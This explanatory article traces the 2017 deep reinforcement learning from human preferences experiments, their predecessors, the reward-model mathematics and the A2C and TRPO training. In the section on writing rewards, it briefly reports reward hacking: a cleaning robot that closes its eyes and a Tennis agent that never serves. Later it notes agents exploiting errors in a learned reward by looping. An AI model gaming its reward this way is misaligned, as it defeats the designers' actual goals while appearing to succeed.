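# Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences: the 2017 MuJoCo and Atari experiments and the origin of RLHF

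## Before 2017: teaching agents by human judgment

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on a reward learned from people's judgments instead of one written by a programmer. AI companies now use it on language models, but the form they adopted comes from experiments with simulated robots and old video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. A neural network learned to predict the answers, and an agent learned to behave in ways that the network scored highly. The paper was a collaboration between Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei at OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. Most of the techniques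 they used were older than the paper.

### Agents, policies and rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment. At each time step the agent receives an observation, such as the joint angles of a robot or the picture on a game screen, and responds with an action. The rule it uses to pick actions is called its policy. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network that maps each observation to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. Normally the environment also returns a number, the reward, at every step, but nobody tells the agent which action would have been right. A learning algorithm runs the policy, collects the rewards and adjusts the network so that well-rewarded behavior becomes more likely.

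The quantity to maximize is the discounted return, a sum of all future rewards in which later ones count for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. In the Atari runs of *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* it was 0.99, so a point scored 100 steps from now was worth about 0.37 of a point scored immediately. Because the return includes future rewards, an agent can learn to take a small loss for a larger gain later. But when a reward arrives, it is unclear which of the last few hundred actions earned it, a difficulty researchers call credit assignment.

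### Simulated robots and Atari games

By 2017 deep reinforcement learning worked well on problems that came with a reward. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, solved more than 20 simulated physics tasks with a single algorithm, network design and set of parameters. Researchers commonly run such tasks in MuJoCo, a physics engine that Todorov, Erez and Tassa introduced in *MuJoCo* (2012). It computes how bodies with many joints move and what happens when they touch the ground. One standard body, the Hopper, is a two-dimensional figure with a torso, a thigh, a leg and a single foot, as described in the software library Gymnasium. The policy receives 11 numbers and sets the torque on three hinges to make the figure hop to the right. By the specifications in EnvPool, another such library, the policy sets six torques for the Half-Cheetah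 and eight for the four-legged Ant.

The second test bed is the Arcade Learning Environment, a program that lets an agent play games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) wanted tasks that were varied, interesting for people, and free of experimenter's bias because someone other than an AI researcher had designed them. The agent sees the 160-by-210-pixel screen and chooses among 18 joystick actions. Its reward is the change in the game's score.

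These tasks are convenient for work on human feedback because they already have a reward. An experimenter can hide it from the agent, have people do the teaching, and then use the hidden reward to measure how much the agent learned. Christiano and colleagues did this with eight robot tasks and seven Atari games.

### Why the reward is hard to write

Even the Hopper task needs a reward function whose numbers someone has to guess. In MushroomRL's source code for the task, the agent's reward is its forward speed, plus 1 for every step on which its torso stays above a set height and tilts by less than 0.2 radians, minus a small penalty for the torques it applies. A person watching a video of the robot cannot see the torques, so Christiano and colleagues removed the torque penalties from their robot tasks.

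Hopping forward is an easy case, though. Christiano and colleagues give the harder example of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings, and it is not clear what that function would be. Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, give an example from medicine. In treatment planning, the designer must assign a numerical value to a patient's death. The choice is fairly arbitrary, and the designer can learn how it changes the treatment only by trial and error.

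A designer in this position tends to write a simpler reward that usually agrees with the real goal, and the agent then optimizes that reward. Reward hacking means getting a high score from that reward through behavior the designer did not want. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no messes and so closes its eyes. A milder case had already appeared in the Atari benchmark. Bellemare and colleagues found that in Tennis, a policy that did nothing scored better than every learning agent they tried, because a player who refuses to play loses no points. They also limited the length of each game, partly because an agent in Tennis could otherwise play forever by never serving.

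*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* supplied much of the stated motive for the 2017 experiments. Christiano and Amodei co-wrote it, and the 2017 paper cites it for the worry that AI systems may pursue objectives other than ours. DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback* by Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), also refers readers to it for background. Besides reward hacking, it describes the problem of scalable oversight, in which designers can tell good behavior from bad but checking takes too many resources to do often. Amodei and colleagues proposed training a model to predict the reward from a small number of checked cases and using its predictions everywhere else. They suggested a toy experiment in which an agent learns an Atari game from a handful of questions about the score. The following year's project was similar, but used comparisons of clips instead of questions about the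 score.

They also warned that a learned reward can itself be hacked if it gives absurdly high values to some unusual situation. Training the reward in advance and then freezing it would keep the agent from influencing it, but would also prevent later corrections.

### Why demonstrations are not enough

If a goal is hard to write down, a person might demonstrate it instead. In imitation learning, the agent copies recorded behavior. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers from the recording which reward the demonstrator seems to have been pursuing, and the agent trains on that reward. Both methods need a person who can perform the task. The Hopper's body is unlike a person's, and a person can't use a joystick to set an Ant's eight torques many times a second. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, had raised the same objection about robots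 with more motors than a simple interface can control, and about skills such as flying a simulated helicopter, which the demonstrator would first have to master.

People can often recognize good behavior that they could not produce. The simplest way to use this ability would be to have a person reward the agent at every step, but deep reinforcement learning may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for a person to judge. So a practical method has to use few human judgments and get the remaining rewards another way. Several groups had worked on this problem before 2017, and they differed mainly in what they asked people to do.

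### Approval by key press: TAMER

Knox and Stone, at the University of Texas at Austin, trained agents using human approval and disapproval. In their system TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a trainer watched the agent on a screen and pressed one key for good and another for bad. A linear model, which is a weighted sum of features of the situation, learned to predict the trainer's response to each possible action, and the agent took the action with the highest prediction. The agent did not add up future rewards, because the trainer was expected to have considered an action's likely consequences when judging it. This makes credit assignment much easier, but it requires an attentive trainer who can tell almost immediately whether an action was good.

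Knox and Stone had nine people train TAMER agents to play Tetris, and told them to expect sessions of about 15 minutes after some practice. By the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines on average, when the most successful automatic methods had still learned practically nothing. Those methods later cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, after thousands of games. Most of the TAMER trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent further. Another 19 people trained a simulated car to get out of a valley, a simpler kind of problem in which the agent observes only position and speed. At least a quarter of the trainers on each task could not program, which is good evidence that lay people can teach this way, but the evidence that the method works on larger problems is much weaker.

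Another weakness of approval as data is that trainers may raise their standards as the agent improves, and so praise the same behavior less later on. Knox and Stone suspected this but had not tested it. A choice between two pieces of behavior should suffer less from this problem, because the better one stays better when standards rise.

*Deep TAMER* added deep networks to TAMER in September 2017, three months after the paper by Christiano and colleagues. Nine people each spent 15 minutes training an agent to play Atari Bowling, and every agent matched or beat its trainer's own score.

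### Comparing whole runs, and comparing clips

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), working in France, used an expert's rankings to train an agent in *APRIL*. They had robot swarms in mind, where the designer knows what the swarm should do but not what reward to give each robot. The agent demonstrates a complete run, the expert says whether it was better than the best run so far, and the program refits its estimate of the expert's preferences. It then picks the next run to show by how useful the expert's answer is likely to be. The estimate is a linear function that gives a weight to each of a number of situations and scores a run by the weighted sum of the shares of time spent in them.

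About 15 rankings were enough to match inverse reinforcement learning, which started from an expert demonstration, on two small problems: the car in the valley and a simulated cancer patient described by tumor size and drug toxicity. In these tests, a program did the ranking in place of a human expert. For example, it preferred the treatment that left the smallest sum of tumor size and toxicity.

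The 2014 system of Akrour and colleagues kept the comparison of long runs and added a model of the user's mistakes. It needed two answers on average to balance a pole on a cart and 15 to keep a simulated bicycle upright. It also taught a real robot, the 58-centimeter humanoid Nao, to reach a target pose such as a raised hand, with 10 answers when the robot's world had 13 states and 24 when it had 20. When the program underestimated how reliable a simulated user was, it asked less informative questions, and the user then made more errors. This finding applies to any system that chooses its own questions.

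These are very small numbers of answers, but each could take a lot of effort. A bicycle run could last 30,000 time steps, and Akrour and colleagues conceded that long demonstrations make ranking errors more likely. In 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli had instead asked about short clips in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*. Their expert saw two clips that started from the same state and chose the one closer to the desired behavior. The clips lasted 10 time steps on most tasks and a few seconds of riding on the bicycle task. Christiano and colleagues later asked people nearly the same question and credited the earlier work. The main difference is that Wilson and colleagues needed a simulator they could reset to any chosen state, so that both clips began alike.

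They used the expert's answers to find a policy directly, without learning a reward. They assumed that the expert had a target policy in mind and preferred clips that more closely resembled what that policy would do, and they searched for the policy that best explained the expert's choices. The method worked on four standard control problems, with policies of 12 to 100 adjustable numbers. On the car-in-the-valley problem, 50 selected questions worked as well as more than 500 random ones, but on the bicycle problem selecting the questions made little difference. The expert was again a program, which compared each clip with a hand-designed target policy.

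### What was new in 2017

Learning from preferences was thus an established line of research, and *Model-Free Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2016) already uses an abbreviation for it, PBRL. Christiano and colleagues cite more than a dozen earlier works and write that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as the two systems of Akrour and colleagues. They say their contribution was to make human feedback work with deep reinforcement learning and to teach agents far more complicated behavior than any earlier system had learned this way. A later survey, *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), also describes the work as an extension of earlier preference-based methods. The paper can be called the origin of RLHF in the sense that later work built on its version of an idea others had invented.

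The claim about scale seems fair. According to Christiano and colleagues, the earlier comparison systems from Akrour's group handled continuous problems with four degrees of freedom or small discrete problems, while the new tasks had dozens of degrees of freedom or used raw game images. They also say that the older systems relied on hand-coded features. This is slightly unfair to *APRIL*, which built its list of situations automatically by grouping the robot's sensor and motor readings. The linear score was probably a more serious limit, since it is not obvious how a weighted sum of time spent in various situations could capture what makes one second of Atari play better than another.

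The other part of the claim is that the method used human time more efficiently. Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips instead of whole runs, so they could collect about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues had used, in less than ten times as much human time. Most of the answers came from contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm, whereas the earlier comparison studies had relied largely on programs to supply the answers.

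*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* replaced the earlier linear models with deep networks, one for the policy and others for the reward. It fitted the reward to people's choices using the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one item is preferred to the other. It trained the policy with two existing reinforcement learning algorithms, TRPO for the robots and A2C for the games.

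## June 2017: learning a reward from pairs of clips

The reward model in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* is a neural network that takes in what happened at one time step and predicts the reward for that step as a single number. It learns only from people's judgments about pairs of clips, without being given the correct reward for any step.

### The question and the four answers

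A clip is a sequence of consecutive observations and actions from the agent's behavior. Clips lasted 1.5 seconds in the robot tasks (15 to 60 time steps, depending on the task) and about 1.7 seconds in the Atari games (25 steps). Christiano and colleagues chose these lengths based on how long people took to compare two clips. People needed a while just to understand the situation when clips were very short, but for longer clips the response time grew roughly linearly with clip length. The researchers tried to use the shortest clips for which this held.

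The person watched two clips and pressed one of four arrow keys, taking three to five seconds on average. The system stored each usable answer as a triple of clip 1, clip 2 and a judgment μ, a pair of numbers that add up to 1.

| Answer | Stored judgment μ | Effect on the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Left clip is better | (1, 0) | Raises the left clip's total reward relative to the right clip's |
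| Right clip is better | (0, 1) | Raises the right clip's total reward relative to the left clip's |
| Tie | (0.5, 0.5) | Pulls the two totals together |
| Can't tell | Nothing stored | None |

A tie is informative because it means the two clips should get about the same total reward, as when both show a pendulum that has fallen over. If the pendulum has left the screen, the person may have nothing to judge, and "can't tell" is the right answer. In the Atari experiments, people were instructed to use that answer only when they were truly confused.

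Contractors were also instructed to pick the clip in which better things happen, and to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip". They were to give a player no credit for having more lives left or being on a later level. They were to treat a clip as average play if the player had died before it began, but as definitely bad if the death was visible. These rules fit the mathematics, which assumes that a person judges a clip by adding up what happens in it.

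### From summed rewards to a probability

The reward model gives every step a reward, and a clip's score is the sum over its steps. Call the two sums S₁ and S₂. The Bradley–Terry model turns them into a predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1:

P(clip 1) = exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(S₁ − S₂)))

The right-hand form shows that the probability depends only on the difference between the sums. Equal sums give a probability of 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 as S₁ − S₂ grows. If S₁ is 1.2 and S₂ is 0.2, the difference is 1 and the predicted probability is 0.731. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other.

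A plain sum gives every step the same weight. Christiano and colleagues point out that this assumes people don't care when something happens within a clip, and that discounting later steps would also have been reasonable. Discounting would have changed little over such short clips. With the Atari discount factor of 0.99, the last of 25 steps would still count 0.79 times as much as the first.

Training then adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is

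loss = −[μ₁ log P(clip 1) + μ₂ log P(clip 2)]

with natural logarithms. The total loss adds this up over all stored comparisons, and the rewards that minimize it are the ones that make people's actual answers most probable. In the example, the loss is 0.313 if the person chose clip 1 and 1.313 if the person chose clip 2. A prediction of 50–50 always costs log 2, or 0.693, so a choice with a loss below that is one the reward model orders correctly. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, still use the same formula on fragments of behavior. They prove that if the total loss falls below log 2, the learned reward agrees with every comparison. That is unlikely to happen with thousands of human answers, some of which contradict each other.

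The method learns a reward for each step, but each judgment covers a whole 25-step clip and doesn't show which step decided it. Each training update therefore raises the reward of every step in the preferred clip and lowers the reward of every step in the other. If both clips show a paddle waiting for the ball, the increase and decrease for waiting roughly cancel. Over many comparisons, events that keep appearing in preferred clips, such as the ball breaking a block, end up with a high reward.

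### Allowing for random answers

As a model of people, the formula has an obvious weakness. When one clip is far better, it gives the wrong answer a probability close to zero, but a person can press the wrong key however easy the question is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, with half of those landing on each clip:

P′(clip 1) = 0.9 × P(clip 1) + 0.05

In the example this gives 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.05 = 0.708. The table compares the loss with and without the adjustment.

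| S₁ and S₂ | Person's answer | Loss, plain formula | Loss with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 0.2 | Clip 1 | 0.313 | 0.345 |
| 1.2 and 0.2 | Tie | 0.813 | 0.788 |
| 1.2 and 0.2 | Clip 2 | 1.313 | 1.231 |
| 10.2 and 0.2 | Clip 2 | 10.000 | 2.995 |

For a tie, the lowest possible loss is 0.693, which the model reaches when the two sums are equal. The adjustment limits the loss from any single answer, as the last row shows. The adjusted probability can't fall below 0.05, so the loss can't exceed −log 0.05, or about 3.0. Under the plain formula, the loss for a wrong answer keeps growing with the gap between the sums.

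The adjustment also reduces the effect of a wrong answer on the rewards. At a gap of 10, a mistaken key press has almost its full effect under the plain formula but less than a thousandth of that under the adjusted one, so the training procedure more or less ignores it. This is good if the person slipped, but the procedure treats a correct answer the same way when the reward model is confidently wrong.

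### What comparisons leave open: offset and scale

Comparisons between clips of equal length can't determine the reward's offset, meaning whether an ordinary step is worth −1, 0 or +10. Adding 10 to the reward model's output at every step raises the sum for each 25-step clip by 250, so the difference between two clips' sums and the predicted probabilities don't change.

If every run lasts equally long, the offset doesn't affect the policy, because it adds the same amount to every run's total reward. It can affect the policy greatly if the agent's actions influence when a run ends. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a grid world in which an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. If an offset changes that to a gain of 1 point per step, the best policy is never to reach the goal. In the paper's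 own grid worlds, learning from summed rewards failed badly until the researchers added a fix.

Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by removing variable-length runs. A robot that fell over received a penalty and carried on, and the Atari agent got no signal when it lost a life or a game ended. Their stated reason was different. Ending a run when the robot falls reveals that falling is bad, even with the true reward hidden. They also shifted the predicted rewards to average zero.

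Doubling every reward doubles every return, so the best policy stays the best. But it changes the fit to people's answers. A gap of 1 between two clips' total rewards becomes a gap of 2, which raises the predicted probability that a person prefers the higher-reward clip from 0.731 to 0.881. The loss is therefore lowest at a particular scale, but that scale mostly reflects how consistently people answered, which doesn't help the policy.

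The scale of the predicted rewards still matters in practice, because reinforcement learning algorithms have settings, such as the learning rate, that suit rewards of a certain size. In a follow-up paper, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) call deep reinforcement learning very sensitive to the scale of the reward. In the 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues rescaled the predicted rewards to a standard deviation of 1 on the robot tasks and 0.05 on Atari. The Atari value let them keep the algorithm settings they used with the real score. Ibarz and colleagues also used 0.05, which they chose by experiment, and renormalized every 100,000 steps.

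Normalization sets the overall size of the rewards, but their relative sizes have to come from the comparisons, and some inconsistency in people's answers helps reveal them. In an example from the 2022 paper by Knox and colleagues, an agent can take 0 for certain or accept an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. A labeler who always picks the higher reward ranks winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing either way, so no number of these answers can distinguish 9 from 11. But if people make more mistakes on close calls than on clear ones, the frequency of their mistakes shows how far apart the options are.

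The synthetic labels of 2017 contained no such mistakes, because the program always picked the clip with the higher true reward. Clips of many steps should reduce the problem, since comparing one large reward with several small ones gives information about their relative sizes.

### The networks, and how to keep them from memorizing

For the robot tasks, the reward model passed the observation and the action through two layers of 64 units. For the Hopper, with 11 observations and three torques, this comes to about 5,200 parameters. Christiano and colleagues say a simpler model would have been enough for these tasks, because their true rewards are second-degree polynomials of the inputs. They wanted a model that would also work for behavior with a more complicated reward.

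The Atari reward model received the last four frames of the game, each 84 by 84 pixels, and did not use the agent's action. The frames passed through four convolutional layers, each of which applied 16 small filters across the whole image. The filters measured 7×7, 5×5, 3×3 and 3×3 pixels in successive layers. A layer of 64 units then led to a single output. A network could have learned to get the reward directly from the score on the screen, so Christiano and colleagues covered the score with a black rectangle in all seven games. They also covered the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro.

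These networks are small, but so was the amount of data. Some robot runs used 700 comparisons, and Ibarz and colleagues estimate that an hour of comparisons yields only a few hundred bits of information. A network with thousands of parameters can memorize the answers to 700 comparisons without learning anything general.

As one safeguard, the system trained an ensemble of three reward models. Each learned from its own random sample of the stored comparisons, as large as the full set but drawn with replacement, so some comparisons appeared several times and others not at all. The system normalized the three outputs separately and averaged them, which dampens errors that only one model makes. It also used disagreement among the models to help choose which clips to show people. Ibarz and colleagues later dropped this method because it did no better than random choice and slowed training.

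Each model also had a validation set, a fraction 1/e (about 37%) of the comparisons, that was kept out of its training. A random draw with replacement misses the same share on average, so the validation set was presumably the comparisons that the model's own draw had left out. With 700 comparisons, it would hold about 258.

The system used the validation set to adjust the strength of L2 regularization, a penalty on the squares of the network's weights that discourages extreme values. It changed the penalty to keep the validation loss 10% to 50% above the training loss. If the training loss is 0.40, for example, the validation loss should be between 0.44 and 0.60. A higher validation loss is a sign that the network is memorizing the training data and needs a stronger penalty, while a lower one suggests that the penalty is too strong. An adjustable penalty makes sense because the right strength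 is likely to change as the data grow from a few comparisons to thousands. The Atari model also used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network during training.

None of this protects against errors on new behavior. The held-out comparisons come from the same pool of clips as the training comparisons, so a low validation loss is no evidence that the reward is right for behavior the agent has never tried.

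### Do people judge a clip by its summed reward?

The method assumes that people compare clips by the sum of the rewards in them. Knox and colleagues argued in 2022 that this describes human judgment poorly. In one of their examples, the first clip shows a car speeding toward a brick wall that it has not hit yet, and the second shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. Only the second car has lost any reward for hitting something, so the first clip has the higher total, but most people would probably choose the second.

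Their alternative is regret, which measures how far the behavior in a clip falls short of the best possible behavior. Let V be the most reward that an agent can expect from a given position onward. When chance plays no part, the regret of a clip is

regret = V(start) − (summed reward in the clip + V(end))

In the grid world with a reward of −1 per step, an agent n steps from the goal has V(start) = −n. A clip of two steps toward the goal has a summed reward of −2 and ends n − 2 steps away, so its regret is 0. A clip of two steps in the wrong direction also has a summed reward of −2 but ends n + 2 steps away, so its regret is 4. Because the summed rewards are equal, the 2017 formula gives each clip a 0.5 probability of being preferred. With regret in place of summed reward, and less regret being better, the same formula gives a probability of 0.98 that people prefer the clip moving toward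 the goal.

Knox and colleagues tested both models on 1,812 judgments from 50 people recruited through the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk. The clips showed a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid, with 50 points for reaching the destination, −50 for hitting a sheep and small penalties for driving. Participants had learned these values beforehand. The average loss was 0.69 for random guessing, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret. Regret fits better, but neither model fits very well. The regret model gave the typical answer a probability of about 0.57, compared with 0.54 for summed reward. The van's moves had no random outcomes, so the test can't show whether people were judging the quality of the decisions or how much the van's position improved.

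The regret model's practical advantage was greatest when data were scarce. With sets of roughly 18 to 90 judgments, it led to near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model. With about 180 or more, both always did, but the summed-reward model relied on a second batch of comparisons that Knox and colleagues had collected solely to improve its performance. Without that batch, it produced policies worse than random driving.

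It is less clear how much of this criticism applies to the 2017 experiments. Their runs had a fixed length, which removes the offset problem, and their contractors were told to judge only what they saw. Someone who followed this instruction strictly would prefer the car that had not yet crashed. Some evidence suggests that such wording works. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) kept the summed-reward model and tried to change how people answer. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers toward summed reward. The effect was statistically significant but small, with nine people in each group.

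Teaching people to calculate a clip's summed reward had a clearer effect on their answers. But the rewards learned from those answers led to good driving less often than rewards learned from untrained people's answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the general difficulty of recovering the right reward from judgments of summed reward. When trained people moved on to a different game, their answers still fitted summed reward less well than untrained people's answers fitted regret. The 2017 instructions probably moved contractors toward adding up rewards, but I doubt they stopped contractors from being influenced by what was about to happen next.

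Even if people do judge by regret, the 2017 method can still work. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that when the formula assumes summed reward but the answers come from regret, the network learns an approximation of the optimal advantage, which is how much worse an action is than the best one available. The best action in any position then scores 0 and all others score less. An agent that treats these scores as rewards does best by always taking the best action, so the optimal policy is unchanged. The scores are also easier to learn from than an ordinary reward, because each one immediately reflects an action's long-term consequences. This fits a suggestion by Christiano and colleagues that their learned rewards were sometimes better shaped than the true ones.

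The argument holds exactly only if the advantage is learned perfectly. If errors push the best score in some positions above 0, an agent may find a loop with a positive total score and keep repeating it to score more. Knox and colleagues conclude that the mistake is not especially harmful as long as the training procedure deals with this, but they consider it simpler to pick the highest-scoring action directly and skip reinforcement learning.

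People can only judge regret if they have some idea of the best possible behavior. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, object that a person may not know this in a complicated task. They propose a compromise in which people score a clip by adding its reward to a rough estimate of what the agent will earn afterwards if it keeps behaving the same way. A person who has watched the agent for a while could plausibly make such an estimate. This score would explain why people prefer a robot that is approaching its goal to one that is moving away, even when their average distances are the same. Unlike regret, it doesn't subtract the value of the starting position, so a clip gets credit for beginning close to the goal. The 2017 instructions told contractors to ignore such advantages.

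The compromise also gives a reason not to make clips too short. In the analysis by Assmus and colleagues, errors in a person's guess about the future matter less as clips get longer, but the same viewing time then covers fewer clips, so chance affects the result more. With a discount factor of 0.99, the guess would still have 79% of its full weight after a 25-step Atari clip. Their experiments on simulated robots support the trade-off, since the best clip length rose with the amount of feedback. But a program generated the preferences from the proposed formula, so the experiments are not evidence that people judge clips this way.

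## June 2017: training the policy on a changing reward

Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model and the policy at the same time, so the policy learned from a reward that kept changing as new comparisons came in.

### A loop of three processes

The system ran three processes at the same time:

1. Acting. The policy moves the robot or plays the game, and the reward model scores every step. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the sum of the scores.
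2. Comparing. A program cuts clips from the recorded behavior and sends pairs of them to a person for judgment.
3. Refitting. The reward model trains on the stored comparisons.

People compare recordings of the policy's behavior, and their answers are used to refit the reward model. The policy continues training on rewards computed with the model's new weights, which produces more behavior to compare.

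The processes are asynchronous, so none waits for another to finish. An Atari run of 50 million time steps took about a day, so the agent completed roughly 2,000 steps while a contractor answered one question. Pausing for every answer would have left the computer idle for about five hours per run, and for much longer when no contractor was working. Occasionally the contractors had to wait. Their instructions were to refresh the page after a minute if the server ran out of clips.

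People saw only a small part of the agent's behavior. In an Atari run with 5,500 comparisons, the clips contained at most 275,000 time steps, or 0.55% of the total. In DeepMind's announcement, Leike and colleagues put the share at around 0.1%, which would fit a run with fewer comparisons.

### A2C for the Atari games

Once the reward model has scored the steps, the rest is ordinary reinforcement learning. A2C and TRPO, which Christiano and colleagues ran mostly with settings that already worked well on such tasks, are both policy gradient methods. They let the policy act for a while and then change its weights in the direction

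∇ log π(a | s) × A(s, a)

averaged over the recorded steps. Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which a change to the weights raises that probability fastest. A(s, a) is the advantage, defined as

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q is the expected return after taking action a, and V is the expected return when the policy chooses for itself. If the policy can expect a return of 4.0 from some position and firing a shot leads to 4.3, the advantage of firing is 0.3 and the update makes firing more likely. A negative advantage makes an action less likely. Unlike the optimal advantage, this one compares an action with the policy's current average, so it can be positive.

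A2C stands for advantage actor-critic. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a network output that estimates V. Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced an earlier version called A3C. With the 2017 setting of five steps per update, the algorithm estimates the advantage of the first action as

A = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + γ⁴r₄ + γ⁵V(s₅) − V(s₀)

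The five rewards come from the reward model, and the critic estimates everything after them.

Sixteen workers play separate copies of the game, each contributing five time steps per update, so an update uses 80 time steps and a full run of 50 million steps makes 625,000 updates. Successive frames of one game look much alike, which makes them poor training data on their own. Earlier algorithms got more varied data by storing old experience and sampling from it at random, whereas parallel games provide variety without that storage.

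In A3C, each worker updates the shared network as soon as it finishes its steps. A2C waits for all the workers to finish and averages their results. When OpenAI released code for A2C, it reported that A2C performed better than its asynchronous implementations and that it had seen no evidence that the noise from asynchronous updates helped. A2C waits only for the game workers, since the reward model trains separately.

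A2C also gives the policy a bonus for staying somewhat random. It measures randomness by entropy:

H = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s)

With 18 possible actions, the policy's entropy H is 0 if it always picks the same one and log 18, or 2.89, if all are equally likely. The algorithm adds β × H to the quantity it maximizes. Mnih and colleagues found that this improved exploration by making the policy less likely to settle too early on a poor way of playing.

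Christiano and colleagues used the standard β of 0.01, so the effect of the bonus depends on the scale of the reward. If advantages stayed fixed, the best policy under this objective would choose between two actions with odds of exp(difference in advantage / β). A difference of 0.01 would give odds of 2.7 to 1, and a difference of 0.05, one standard deviation of the normalized Atari reward, would give odds of 148 to 1.

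The learning rate started at 0.0007 and fell linearly, on a schedule that would have reached zero after 80 million steps. Training stopped at 50 million, when the rate was still about 0.00026, so the policy could still respond to late changes in the reward.

### TRPO for the robots

A policy gradient gives a direction for the update but doesn't determine how far to go. Too large a step can ruin the policy, and the ruined policy then produces the data for the next update. Trust region policy optimization, or TRPO, deals with this by limiting how much the policy can change at once. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, state each update as a small optimization problem:

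maximize the average of [π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)] × A_old(s, a)

subject to average KL(π_old ‖ π_new) ≤ δ

The first line is the surrogate objective, which uses actions recorded under the old policy to estimate how well a slightly different policy would do. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take an action, that action's advantage counts double. The estimate is reliable only while the two policies are similar, so the second line limits how much they can differ.

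KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p / q)

Schulman and colleagues set δ to 0.01 in their robot experiments. If a policy has two equally likely actions, this allows a single update to raise the probability of one of them from 50% to about 57%.

Their theory actually supports a penalty instead of a limit. They proved that the return can't fall if each update maximizes the surrogate objective minus C times the largest KL divergence in any situation, where

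C = 4εγ / (1 − γ)²

and ε is the size of the largest advantage. With the discount factor of 0.995 that Christiano and colleagues used for the robots, C is about 159,000 times ε, so the steps would be tiny. The limit allows larger steps but gives up the strict guarantee. In tests by Schulman and colleagues, TRPO learned to make simulated robots hop and walk, while a similar method with a fixed penalty did not get them to move forward.

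TRPO measures each change from the previous policy, so the reference moves with every update. Ten updates of the maximum size in the same direction would raise the probability of the action in the example from 50% to above 95%. The limit therefore controls how fast the policy changes but not how far it goes. That suits a robot whose first policy is random and not worth staying close to. Later work on language models added a KL penalty measured from a fixed reference model, which discourages the policy from moving far from that model. Limits on single updates are still used for language models too. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) builds on TRPO's guarantee and restricts the KL divergence between a language model's old and new policies.

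The robot experiments used one more setting, λ = 0.97, which controls how TRPO estimates advantages. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, start from the critic's prediction error at each step:

dₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The advantage of the first action is then a weighted sum of this error and later ones:

A = d₀ + (γλ)d₁ + (γλ)²d₂ + …

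If λ is 0, the estimate uses one actual reward and depends on the critic for the rest. If λ is 1, it uses all the later rewards, which removes the critic's bias but adds a lot of noise. With the 2017 settings, the weights halve about every 20 steps.

### Why a moving reward favored policy gradients

Christiano and colleagues wanted an algorithm that could cope with a changing reward, and chose policy gradient methods because these methods had already worked on such a problem. They cite *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016). In that method, known as GAIL, one network learns to distinguish an agent's behavior from an expert's recorded demonstrations, and the agent earns reward for behavior that the network classifies as the expert's. Ho and Ermon alternated updates of this network with TRPO steps, so the reward changed every time the policy did. On the larger MuJoCo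 tasks, their agents almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. This is good evidence that TRPO can learn from a changing reward, although GAIL's reward always depended on the same demonstrations, while the comparisons used in 2017 kept changing.

The 2017 paper doesn't explain why policy gradient methods are robust to a changing reward. One likely reason is that A2C and TRPO learn from fresh behavior, scored by a recent reward model, and then discard that data. An algorithm that reuses a large store of old experience would also reuse rewards from outdated reward models, unless it recalculated them.

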